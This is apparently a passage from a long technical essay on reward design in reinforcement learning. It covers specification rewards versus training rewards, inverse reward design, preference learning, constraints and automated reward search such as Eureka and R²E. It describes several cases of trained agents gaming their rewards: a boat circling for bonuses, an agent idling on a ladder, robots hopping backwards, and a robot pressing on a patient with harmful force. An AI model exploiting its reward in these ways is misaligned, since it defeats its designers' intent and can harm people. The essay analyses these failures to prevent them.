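| Added shaping | 97% | the paper does not say whether this comes from participants' answers or from their rewards |
| Wrote a reward that failed to encode the task | 53% | the optimal-policy test, applied to every placement of food and water |
| Overfitted the reward | 15 of 22 | a reward they had tried and rejected did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm |
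| Scored how good each state was | 83% | remarks made while working |
| Considered accumulated reward | 30% | remarks made while working |

Participants didn't need shaping, because all the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward. But they had a reason to try it, since shaping often speeds up learning in this world and the ten participants whose agents performed best over the whole of training earned a $10 bonus. Participants were therefore competing to write a good training reward, while the 53% figure comes from judging their rewards as specifications.

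The 97% may also be too high, because the paper describes punishing hunger as shaping. That description would include [−1, −1, 0, 0], even though this reward specifies the same task as the metric.

Whether a reward encoded the task depended heavily on the layout. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 participants therefore wrote a reward that worked only in the easier layout, and they could have watched an agent behave perfectly there even though their specification was faulty. Since the test used each participant's own discount factor, some failures may come from a short horizon rather than from the four reward values.

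### A weak measure of overfitting

The evidence for overfitting is less convincing. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. They trained agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. A submission counted as overfit if, under any of the three algorithms, a reward the participant had tried but not submitted produced over 20,000 more steps without hunger in a million training steps.

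One participant had tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, the first scored 138,092 and the second scored 1,031, so anyone who later uses the submitted reward with DDQN would get a much lower score.

However, a submission passes only if it is best, or nearly best, under all three algorithms. Suppose a participant tried four rewards (the average was 4.1) and the algorithms ranked them independently. A reward picked at random would come first under all three only 1 time in 64. The computational experiments had already found almost no agreement between most of these algorithms, so the measure could indicate widespread overfitting even if nobody had tuned anything.

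The test also never ran the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen. It therefore can't show that the submitted reward did better with them, which the formal definition of overfitting requires. A second measure, based on the average over all three algorithms, found overfitting in 11 of 24 cases. It is less sensitive to one bad match, but it also leaves out the participant's chosen algorithm and settings.

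### Scores for states that look like preferences

The 83% and 30% figures come from thematic analysis, a method of sorting people's statements into patterns. Booth and colleagues summarised every statement in a short code, grouped the resulting 990 codes into 212 detailed themes, and then grouped those into 10 broad ones. This sorting depends on judgement. People also don't say everything they think, so someone who considered accumulated reward silently would not count towards the 30%.

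Most participants ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being both, the worst. This participant said that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger, and gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty.

This ranking doesn't account for how often the agent can receive each value. By the same rough calculation as earlier, an agent that drinks forever averages 0.17 per step under this reward. Alternating between water and food averages 0.31 when they are 3 steps apart but −0.09 when they are 9 steps apart, so the optimal policy in the harder layout never eats.

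A reader who tried to infer the task from these numbers would also get it wrong. The instructions asked for an agent that eats as much as possible. The reward, however, gives 0.3 to an agent that is hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to one that has eaten but is thirsty, so the designer appears to value water more than food. Another participant said of one entry, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value", so there was no preference to infer from it.

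Booth and colleagues conclude that ignoring accumulation was the main cause of invalid rewards. Their study shows that the two were associated in some cases, but scoring states did not always lead to failure. Of the 30 participants, 25 scored states and 14 wrote valid rewards, so at least 9 did both. Thinking about accumulation did not guarantee success either, since one participant warned about collecting reward at the water and still wrote an invalid reward.

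A one-hour session is much shorter than most research projects, but it is still striking that so many trained people wrote a faulty specification when the reward was only four numbers. A robot reward with 16 weights can go wrong in many more ways, although its designers also have more time to find the errors.

### What readers of the driving papers could not find out

In the survey of driving research, Knox and colleagues examined ten papers closely and found that eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the optimal policies. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and of those, only the one on the racing game discussed the harm it did.

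Only three of the eight papers reported the return, and most evaluated their trained cars with other measures, such as collision rates. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether bad driving comes from the learning algorithm or the reward. Suppose a trained car crashes on 15% of its drives and has an average return of 700. If a careful drive would return 900, the algorithm has failed to find the driving that earns the most reward, and a better algorithm might help. If a careful drive would return 500, the algorithm has found driving that earns more reward than careful driving does, and a better algorithm could make the driving worse.

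If the return of a blended reward rises from 700 to 800 during training, the car may have improved at the task or merely collected more of the hints. A reader needs separate totals for the task reward and the hints to know which happened.

Knox and colleagues also asked how the rewards were designed. Researchers answered for eight papers, and all described some form of trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. These eight papers overlap with the eight that used shaping, but they include both papers with unshaped rewards, so even a reward without hints can have weights that depend on how a particular learner behaved.

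Booth and colleagues later overstate this result, citing it as showing that all the surveyed publications reported trial and error. The survey covered 19 publications, and the eight accounts came from correspondence, not from the papers. Knox and colleagues suspect that most papers without an account of the design process used trial and error, but they had no accounts for the other 11.

### Comparisons between algorithms

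A reward's history matters most when researchers use the reward to compare algorithms. Giving every algorithm the same reward is fair for some purposes. In *CARO*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) use the same reward to train four policies for a four-legged robot, one with their own method and three with alternatives. They argue that tests with new loads and terrain therefore compare how well the methods adapt, not their training objectives.

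When methods share a reward, differences in their results can't be explained by different objectives, but tuning can still favor one method. If designers choose the weights while training one of the methods, that method gets a reward suited to it, and the others are trained on a reward that wasn't tuned for them. A reader would need to know which method the designers used when they set the weights.

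Tuning the reward separately for each method would remove this advantage, but it would take a lot of computation. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training takes about four hours per method on a laptop. Trying 20 versions of the reward with each of the four methods would take about 320 hours, or nearly two weeks.

Ablation studies, which remove one part of an algorithm to see whether it helped, have the same problem. Their results can be even more misleading when the blended reward also serves as the score. Suppose the full algorithm earns 60 for the task and 40 from hints, and the reduced one earns 80 and 10. The full algorithm has the higher total return, 100 to 90, although the reduced one does the task better. If the paper publishes only the totals, the removed part looks useful.

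Removing a term from the reward doesn't show why the designer included it either. If performance falls without the torque penalty, we learn only that the penalty had an effect. It may have measured something that the researchers' score also captures, or it may have helped the agent learn.

Automated design tools can build in the same bias. Booth and colleagues note that such tools usually optimise the reward first, then hold it fixed while searching for other choices, such as the structure of the neural network. Every network in the second search therefore learns from a reward chosen for an earlier network. They suggest optimising the reward and the other choices together.

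### Treating the written reward as evidence

If a written reward is an unreliable statement of what its designer wanted, a robot could treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted instead of as a definition. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea. A designer usually picks a reward that works in the situations they have in mind, so the reward is good evidence about what they want in those situations and poor evidence about anything else.

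They describe each trajectory ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, and a reward by a list of weights, one for each feature. Let w be the weights the designer wrote, w\* the weights that express the true goal, and M the environment the designer had in mind. An agent model π predicts what the agent will do in M when it is given a particular reward. Write φ̄(w) for the average features of the behaviour that w produces. The probability that the designer writes w is then

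P(w | w\*, M) ∝ exp( β w\* · φ̄(w) )

The product w\* · φ̄(w) is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces, so designers are more likely to write rewards that lead to behaviour they like. The number β measures how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 the designer chooses a reward at random, and at a high β the designer almost always writes one of the best rewards available.

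Bayes' rule turns this round to give the probability of each possible goal:

P(w\* | w, M) ∝ P(w\*) · exp( β w\* · φ̄(w) ) / Z(w\*)

P(w\*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. Z(w\*) is the sum of exp( β w\* · φ̄(v) ) over every reward v the designer could have written. Dividing by it keeps a goal from looking likely merely because it assigns a high score to everything.

For example, suppose a robot can reach its target in six steps on dirt or four on grass. Each step costs 1, and the designer may or may not want each step on grass to cost 1 more. The written reward makes the robot take the dirt path, and the only alternative reward would have made it cross the grass. Here β = 1.

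| True goal | Return by dirt | Return by grass | Probability of writing this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra cost for grass | −6 | −4 | 12% |
| Extra cost for grass | −6 | −8 | 88% |

If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the robot should now be 88% sure that the designer wants it to avoid grass.

Suppose the robot later meets lava, which the designer never thought about. The written reward gives lava a weight of 0. But M contained no lava, so the robot would have taken zero steps on lava there under any reward, and the weight of lava in w\* drops out of the formula. The written 0 is therefore no evidence that lava is harmless, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

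Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this uncertainty with cautious planning. The robot samples possible goals and picks a route that does well even under the worst of them. They tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps added 5% lava. Robots that used the inferred goals entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings, though it did less well when the written reward relied on a classifier trained without lava.

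A robot that plans cautiously avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question. The method also has to solve a planning problem many times, and it can find only goals that the chosen features can express.

### If the designer tuned the reward to a weak learner

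The formula contains the agent model π, so the inference depends on which learner the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the designer expects a near-optimal agent. But designers who work by trial and error respond to what their own learner does, and that learner may be far from optimal.

Suppose a designer wants the boat in a race like Coast Runners to finish, and can either reward only finishing or add a bonus for hitting blocks. With a weak learner, the plain reward produces aimless driving, while the bonus guides the boat round the course to the finish, so the designer sensibly includes it. But a near-optimal agent would finish under the plain reward and drive in circles under the reward with the bonus.

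Someone applies the formula with β = 1 to two possible goals, finishing the race and circling through blocks. Each is worth 3 if the boat does it and 0 otherwise, and both seem equally likely beforehand.

| Agent model in the formula | Effect of the written reward | Effect of the plain reward | Inferred probability that the designer wanted the boat to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal agent | circles | finishes | 5% |
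| The designer's weak learner | finishes | neither | 66% |

The method assigns 95% probability to the opposite of what the designer wanted if it uses the wrong agent model. With the right model, it gives the designer's actual goal the higher probability, but some uncertainty remains because a designer who wanted circling would have found both rewards equally useless and might have written either.

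The problem is the assumption about the agent, not the general formula, which accepts any agent model. But applying the formula requires knowing which algorithm, settings and training time the designer used. The experts in Hungry Thirsty often changed the algorithm and the reward together, so even a full record might not identify a single learner.

Booth and colleagues see their study as support for inverse reward design, since many participants wrote rewards that were right in some layouts and wrong in others. It does support the method, but it also exposes a weakness. The model assumes design errors are independent accidents, whereas most participants scored states in the same short-sighted way. If someone designs [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] for the layout where food and water are 9 steps apart, a near-optimal agent drinks forever, and the method infers that the designer wanted this. Hadfield-Menell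 and colleagues list such systematic errors as a topic for future work.

Inverse reward design may also leave open whether a reward term is only a training hint or part of the goal. Suppose the robot in the first example trained only on flat ground, where walking well needs little torque. A designer who wants to save energy and one who only wants a good walker would both be happy with the result, so the formula would give both goals similar probabilities. When the robot met a steep hill, it would then at least be uncertain how much torque matters, instead of assuming the written weight is correct.

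### When people's choices express value

A designer who learns a reward from human preferences doesn't have to write down hints, but the preferences can still contain them. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it but expect the vegetables to make her healthier. An assistant that assumes she likes the taste will keep cooking vegetables, when looking for a healthier ice cream could help her more.

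In the usual method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a learning algorithm finds the rewards that best explain their choices, on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Marklund and colleagues consider people who also think about what will happen after the clip ends, and so judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value V of its last state.

Suppose two clips start in the same state s₀ and last one step, ending in s₁ and s₁′. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns a difference into a probability. The person chooses the first clip with probability

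σ( [r(s₀) + V(s₁)] − [r(s₀) + V(s₁′)] ) = σ( V(s₁) − V(s₁′) )

The algorithm assumes that the learned reward r̂ generated the choice, so its probability is

σ( [r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁)] − [r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁′)] ) = σ( r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) )

To fit the choices, the algorithm must make r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) equal to V(s₁) − V(s₁′). If chains of such comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so the true reward affects it only through V.

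This theorem assumes narrow conditions: unlimited data, comparisons of single steps from a shared starting state, and people who choose exactly as described. With longer clips, the standard method learns a mixture of reward and value. The result also concerns the value people have in mind, so if they are wrong about how a situation will turn out, the algorithm learns their mistake as if it were part of the goal.

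A learned reward of this kind can be worse than a hand-written one with a small hint. In the earlier three-state example with ε = 1/30, the learned reward keeps the agent in the unrewarding intermediate state whenever the goal's reward exceeds about 1.04.

Marklund and colleagues recount a suggestive case from a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, who trained agents on learned rewards in Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. The learned reward was given for being near success, and the agent could keep collecting it there, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game. Nobody had written a bonus for the ladder, so no formula contained a term that a reader could question.

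Whether preference learning causes this failure depends on how people make their choices. They might judge how good each action is compared with the best available one, instead of how promising the resulting state is. This quantity is called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the outcome of an action is certain, Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′), so the advantage is A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s). This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping with the value function as the potential, so the optimal policies stay the same. An agent gains nothing by waiting on a ladder, because the advantage is always 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one.

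The guarantee applies when the reward is the exact advantage. According to Marklund and colleagues, a 2024 study by Knox and others found that agents performed poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. One possible cause is that small errors make the total reward for some loop of actions slightly positive, so the agent can gain reward by repeating the loop for as long as the episode lasts.

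## Ways of keeping the specification and the training reward apart

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward function twice. The first definition states the problem, and the second is a setting of the learner, like the learning rate. A designer can then change the second to make learning work without changing what counts as success. They compare this with the discount factor, which can also have one value in the problem and another inside the algorithm.

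### The two-reward procedure

Booth and colleagues offer the idea as a takeaway for practitioners and do not test it. A designer could put it into practice like this:

1. Write down the specification reward, its discount factor, the rules that end an episode and the length of a time step. Check them, then fix them before training starts.
2. Give each learner its own training reward, which can begin as a copy of the specification. Tune only this reward, and allow every learner the same number of attempts.
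3. Run each trained policy in separate test episodes and record its return under both rewards.
4. Choose between training rewards, and between algorithms, by the specification return. For the final comparison, train again with new random seeds.

Recording the second return takes almost no extra computation, because it only requires summing a different reward over the same trajectories. The two returns are most informative when compared with those of a known good policy. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for each parcel it delivers in an hour, and the designer adds a training bonus of 0.1 for each metre it moves towards its destination. Each delivery covers 30 metres, so it earns 4 under the training reward. The table gives made-up results for two algorithms and for a person who drives the robot by remote control.

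| Driver | Specification return | Training return |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a remote control | 20 | 80 |
| First algorithm | 2 | 140 |
| Second algorithm | 2 | 15 |

The first algorithm got a higher training return than the person, and the two algorithms got equally bad specification returns. Both returns are needed to see that the algorithms failed for different reasons. The first found a behavior that gets more training reward than delivering parcels, probably driving back and forth, so the training reward is bad. The second scored lower than the person under both rewards. Delivering parcels properly would have raised its training return, so the problem is the learner.

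Improving the second learner would not be enough, because a stronger one could learn to exploit the bonus as the first algorithm did. The designer also has to fix the bonus, for example by making it potential-based.

Algorithms should be compared only by their return under the specification, since doubling a training reward doubles its return without improving the policy. In an ablation study of a parcel-delivery agent, the experimenter would remove a component of the algorithm, retune the training reward, and then count the parcels delivered. Retuning takes more computation, but it makes a drop in deliveries less likely to come from a training reward that suited only the full algorithm.

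The procedure can't detect a wrong specification. A robot that damages the parcels it delivers can still score well in both columns. A designer who notices this can add damage to the specification and rescore the stored trajectories, provided the trajectories include a record of the damage. The designer can then compare the old policies again without retraining them.

### Shaping that fades out

A risky hint can be withdrawn during training. The learner trains on r + λF, where r is the specification reward, F is the shaping term and λ is a weight that falls from 1 to 0. Once λ reaches 0, the training reward is the specification, so F no longer affects which policy is optimal. Knox and colleagues apply the same principle when they suggest starting with a light crash penalty and raising it to its true value.

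The guarantee applies to the final reward but not the final policy. In the earlier example of an agent two steps from its goal, going back and forth forever is optimal until the bonus for progress falls below about 0.27 (γ = 0.9) or 0.02 (γ = 0.99). If the bonus falls steadily from 1 to 0, this wrong behaviour is optimal for the first 73% of the schedule when γ = 0.9 and the first 98% when γ = 0.99.

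Training should continue for some time after the bonus reaches 0 (λ = 0), because otherwise the agent has very little time to learn the right behaviour. By then the agent may also have stopped exploring, so it might never reach the goal and discover its mistake. If the agent learns from stored experience, the designer also has to recalculate the stored rewards, or old bonuses will keep influencing what it learns.

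Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies at any weight λ, so λ doesn't need to be reduced on a schedule. Fading, which gradually reduces λ, is more useful for hints that don't fit that form. If the specification return drops as λ shrinks, the agent still depended on the hint and the withdrawal hasn't worked.

### Constraints in place of penalty terms

Designers usually discourage damage with a penalty, whose weight is hard to choose. A constraint replaces the weight with a limit. The task is then to

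maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the policy's expected return, C(π) is its expected cost and d is the limit. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes constraints as a more direct way to specify behaviour, using indicator costs. Such a cost is 1 on a step when some event happens and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of steps with that event.

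A common way to train under a constraint is to maximise J(π) − μ(C(π) − d) and keep adjusting the multiplier μ:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it. It acts as a penalty weight in the training reward, but the algorithm sets it to enforce the limit, which is part of the specification.

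Suppose the warehouse robot can drive in two ways and may choose between them at random each hour. The designer allows it to touch shelves on at most 3% of steps.

| Way of driving | Parcels per hour | Steps touching a shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 24 | 6% |
| Careful | 18 | 1% |
| Fast 40% of the time, careful 60% | 20.4 | 3% |

The mixture is the best policy within the limit, but no fixed penalty makes it the only optimal policy. If the penalty for each percentage point of contact is less than 1.2 parcels, driving fast all the time is optimal but breaks the limit. If the penalty is more than 1.2, driving carefully all the time is optimal but gives up 2.4 parcels an hour. At exactly 1.2, every mixture is equally good.

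An exact solution to the constrained problem is guaranteed to respect the limit on average, whereas fading out the shaping guarantees nothing about damage. However, training gives only an approximate solution. In this example, the multiplier may hover around 1.2 while the policy switches between fast and careful driving. Training could end on either, so the designer has to measure the final policy's contact rate. The agent will also break the limit during training, because the multiplier rises only after a violation.

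Specifications that use constraints can still contain hints about how to do the task. A limit on lane changes, like a penalty for them, can stop a car from changing lanes to avoid a pedestrian. Roy concludes that no single method of reward specification suits every application.

### Eureka and automated reward search

In automated search, a program tunes the training reward while the task metric stays fixed. The program looks for what Singh and colleagues call the optimal reward, which is the one that makes a given learner do best on that metric. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate in a large set, which is impossible when a reward can be any piece of code.

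Eureka, which NVIDIA introduced in 2023, had the language model GPT-4 write the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of the search:

- The language model reads a description of the task and the source code of the environment, then writes a batch of reward functions.
- The system trains a policy on each one and keeps the reward whose policy gets the best task score.
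- It summarises how each component of that reward changed during training, and the language model uses the summary to write the next batch.

In one such round, the task was to make a simulated robot press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards from the same task description, and the system trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded.

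According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka matched expert reward design in 83% of 29 environments, including one in which a robotic hand spins a pen. Eureka still needed a specification, because its search depends on performance metrics that someone has already defined, as *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out.

### Eureka's successors

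Eureka builds each new batch of rewards on the single best candidate, and later systems try to make better use of the others. REvolve (2025) keeps several separate populations of rewards and combines the good ones. RF-Agent (2026) arranges past attempts in a tree and decides which branch to extend. CARD (2025) saves training time by rejecting a new reward if it fails to rank stored successes above stored failures.

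*R²E* (Chang, Liu et al., 2026) gives the language model three roles. An "Explorer" proposes unusual rewards, a "Guardian" makes small, stabilising changes to the best one, and an "Evolver" combines good ones. The search starts with mostly Explorer proposals and ends with none. It keeps the five best rewards found so far, so a bad round can't erase earlier progress. The learner never receives the task metric, which is used only to select rewards.

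Chang and colleagues compared their system with three others on six robot tasks, using the same language model and number of candidates for each. Their scale sets 0 at the result of training on a sparse reward and 1 at the result of training on the benchmark's hand-written reward. The last column applies their formula to the published results and leaves out the cabinet-opening task.

| Method | Reported average | Average without the cabinet task |
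|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| *RF-Agent* | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| *R²E* | 2.49 | 1.36 |

All four still beat the hand-written rewards on average, but by much less. The hand-written reward scored 0.123 on the cabinet task, so a perfect score of 1 counts as 8.1 on this scale and makes up over half of *R²E*'s total. REvolve's published average appears wrong, since the same formula gives 1.97. Chang and colleagues also report the highest average success rate on eight two-handed tasks.

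*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six earlier methods more independently, but it does not include *R²E*. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search. The comparison used 21 robot tasks from four benchmarks. REvolve was the strongest on three of the benchmarks, and none of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

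The study also tested 30 individual design choices and found that only four clearly helped. One was selecting rewards by task success, which supports judging training rewards with a separate metric. Part of that benefit is to be expected, because task success was also the final measure on many of the tasks. Two new methods that combined a few simple choices came first and second overall, so elaborate search strategies may add little.

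### Overfitting and flawed metrics in automated search

This kind of search fits the reward to one learner because it scores each candidate by the policy that learner produces. *RF-Agent* trained its policies with one well-tuned version of PPO. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also fixed the learner for each benchmark, and used a modest one on some tasks because a stronger learner succeeds with almost any reasonable reward. A reward found this way could therefore lose its advantage when someone upgrades the algorithm.

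The search can also select a reward by luck. Suppose 40 rewards all produce policies that succeed half the time, and the search scores each policy over ten episodes. There is an 89% chance that at least one policy scores 80% or more. *R²E* guards against a lucky run by retraining with the selected reward on five random seeds. This doesn't test whether the reward is overfitted to one learning algorithm, which retraining with a second algorithm would do.

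The winning rewards are not reliable statements of the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared each round's best reward with the benchmark's own for four methods on ten tasks, using EPIC, the distance described earlier. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in 1 of the 40 cases and rose in 10, although the policies improved. The benchmark rewards also contain shaping, so distance from them only approximates distance from the task. Still, the search produced better training rewards without bringing them closer to the benchmark's statement of the goal.

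A flawed metric causes more serious trouble, because the search selects whatever scores well on it. To check for such flaws, two of the study's authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies. Of the 67 clips from two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's target reward, and the raters judged the movement in all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place. These earned comparable rewards, so the metric itself was at fault, not just the learning.

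Whether an odd gait matters depends on what the robot is for. But a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch clearly failed, even though it scored well, because at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A separate specification would have helped only if it included contact force.

### From objectives to reward terms

Shi and Knox offer a framework for the specification itself. The designer starts from a description of the task and keeps asking why each objective matters until the answer is something people value for its own sake. For a trip by car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, while "avoid tolls" is a way to save money. The designer then picks measurable outcomes, such as the trip's duration in seconds and cost in dollars, and uses the causal graph described earlier to remove duplicates.

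This first step filters out hints. Rewarding a car for avoiding traffic, rather than for saving time, would push it onto a longer, slower road.

The last step finds the weights by asking for preferences. Each trajectory has a list of outcomes x, and its return is w · x, where w is the list of weights. If a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, the weights must satisfy

w · (x_A − x_B) ≥ 0

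Each answer cuts away part of the space of possible weights, and the next question aims to cut the remainder roughly in half. With only time and money to weigh, the questions might go like this:

| Question | Answer | Possible value of a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Would you pay $10 to save 10 minutes? | No | less than $1 |
| Would you pay $4.14? | Yes | $0.41 to $1 |
| Would you pay $6.68? | No | $0.41 to $0.67 |

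The odd amounts come from halving the angle of the weight vector, because only the vector's direction affects the ranking. The questions describe invented outcomes, so the designer doesn't need recorded trips. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of weights and κ is larger when the designer wants more precision.

Shi and Knox prove that their method for choosing outcomes finds the least demanding set that covers the objectives, and they take the limit on the number of questions from earlier work on optimisation. They report no experiments, so they did not train a policy on a resulting reward or ask people the questions. The proofs assume that causes are known, preferences follow a weighted sum and answers are correct. The method never asks for the same information twice, so no contradiction would reveal a mistaken answer.

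If the chosen outcomes give too weak a learning signal, Shi and Knox also allow the designer to add shaping terms based on causes of those outcomes. Under the two-reward procedure, those terms would go only into the training reward, and the weights people had agreed to would not change.

### The case against requiring a specification reward

All these methods require someone to write down a standard in advance, which is often impossible. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the true metric is hard to state in many settings, and that their own way of studying reward design would not readily apply there. For example, measuring how well a robot has bathed a patient is much harder than counting parcels.

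Designers also discover what they want by watching what an agent does. In the humanoid tasks, for example, nobody had thought to forbid hopping backwards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports similar surprises in the research itself, where some task descriptions turned out to be inaccurate and some camera views hid the outcome that mattered. A designer who had fixed the specification at the start would have had to revise it.

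The two-reward procedure can accommodate revisions if the designer records each one and the reason for it. A harder objection is that a single rule may never capture what the designer learns by watching the policy. In that case, the designer can use the reward only as a training tool and judge the policy directly.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), give a theoretical argument for this view. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

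J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. A change of policy can improve one and worsen the other.

In one example, a robot's owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values each at 1, but the written reward counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it, this omission never reverses the owner's ranking, but it can do so if the outcome is random. Cleaning only the attic, with certainty, is worth 1 under both rewards. Cleaning the attic and kitchen with probability 0.9 each is worth 0.9 under the written reward and 1.8 to the owner, so it ranks lower than the first option under the written reward and higher for the owner.

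Skalse and colleagues prove that such a disagreement exists whenever all randomised policies are allowed, unless the two rewards rank policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value. A reward learned from data will almost never match the true one exactly. They therefore suggest that learned rewards are "perhaps best viewed as auxiliaries to policy learning", and recommend training in a safe, controlled setting and validating the policy before deploying it.

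They also warn against drawing strong conclusions, because a single misordered pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if no learner would ever find those policies, and because people have usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. The theorem also applies to hand-written rewards. A reward for delivering parcels is a stand-in for everything else people care about, so writing it by hand does not make it safe to maximise without limit.

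Some evidence also suggests that a reward search can work without a numerical metric. One method in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* chose rewards using only a vision-language model's ratings of video frames. It came second in the overall ranking, ahead of all six published methods, although the paper's text lists REvolve as an exception. But the ratings were least accurate for good policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 for high-scoring policies, compared with about 0.23 for human raters. Such a judge may stop being useful as the policies improve.

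### The standard of success each side must supply

Someone who relies on a specification reward must supply the function and its discount factor, and must show that people agree with how it ranks important outcomes, including gambles between them. This evidence remains useful when the learner changes. A fair comparison of algorithms also requires this evidence, because the algorithms need a common score.

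Someone who relies on testing the policy has to choose the test situations, measurements and pass marks before seeing the results. Watching videos is not enough, and force has to be measured with a sensor. In the clips of robots that assist patients, human ratings of whether the task was done had a correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark score, partly because the raters could not see contact. The designer should also keep the final tests out of reward tuning, or they become another metric for the search to exploit.

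Showing that a policy rarely fails can take a great deal of testing. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, it has to complete about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that it matches the crash rate of a sober teenage driver, roughly one per 75,000 km by the earlier estimate, would take about 225,000 km without a crash. The result applies only to the policy that was tested, so testing has to start again after retraining, even if the reward is the same.
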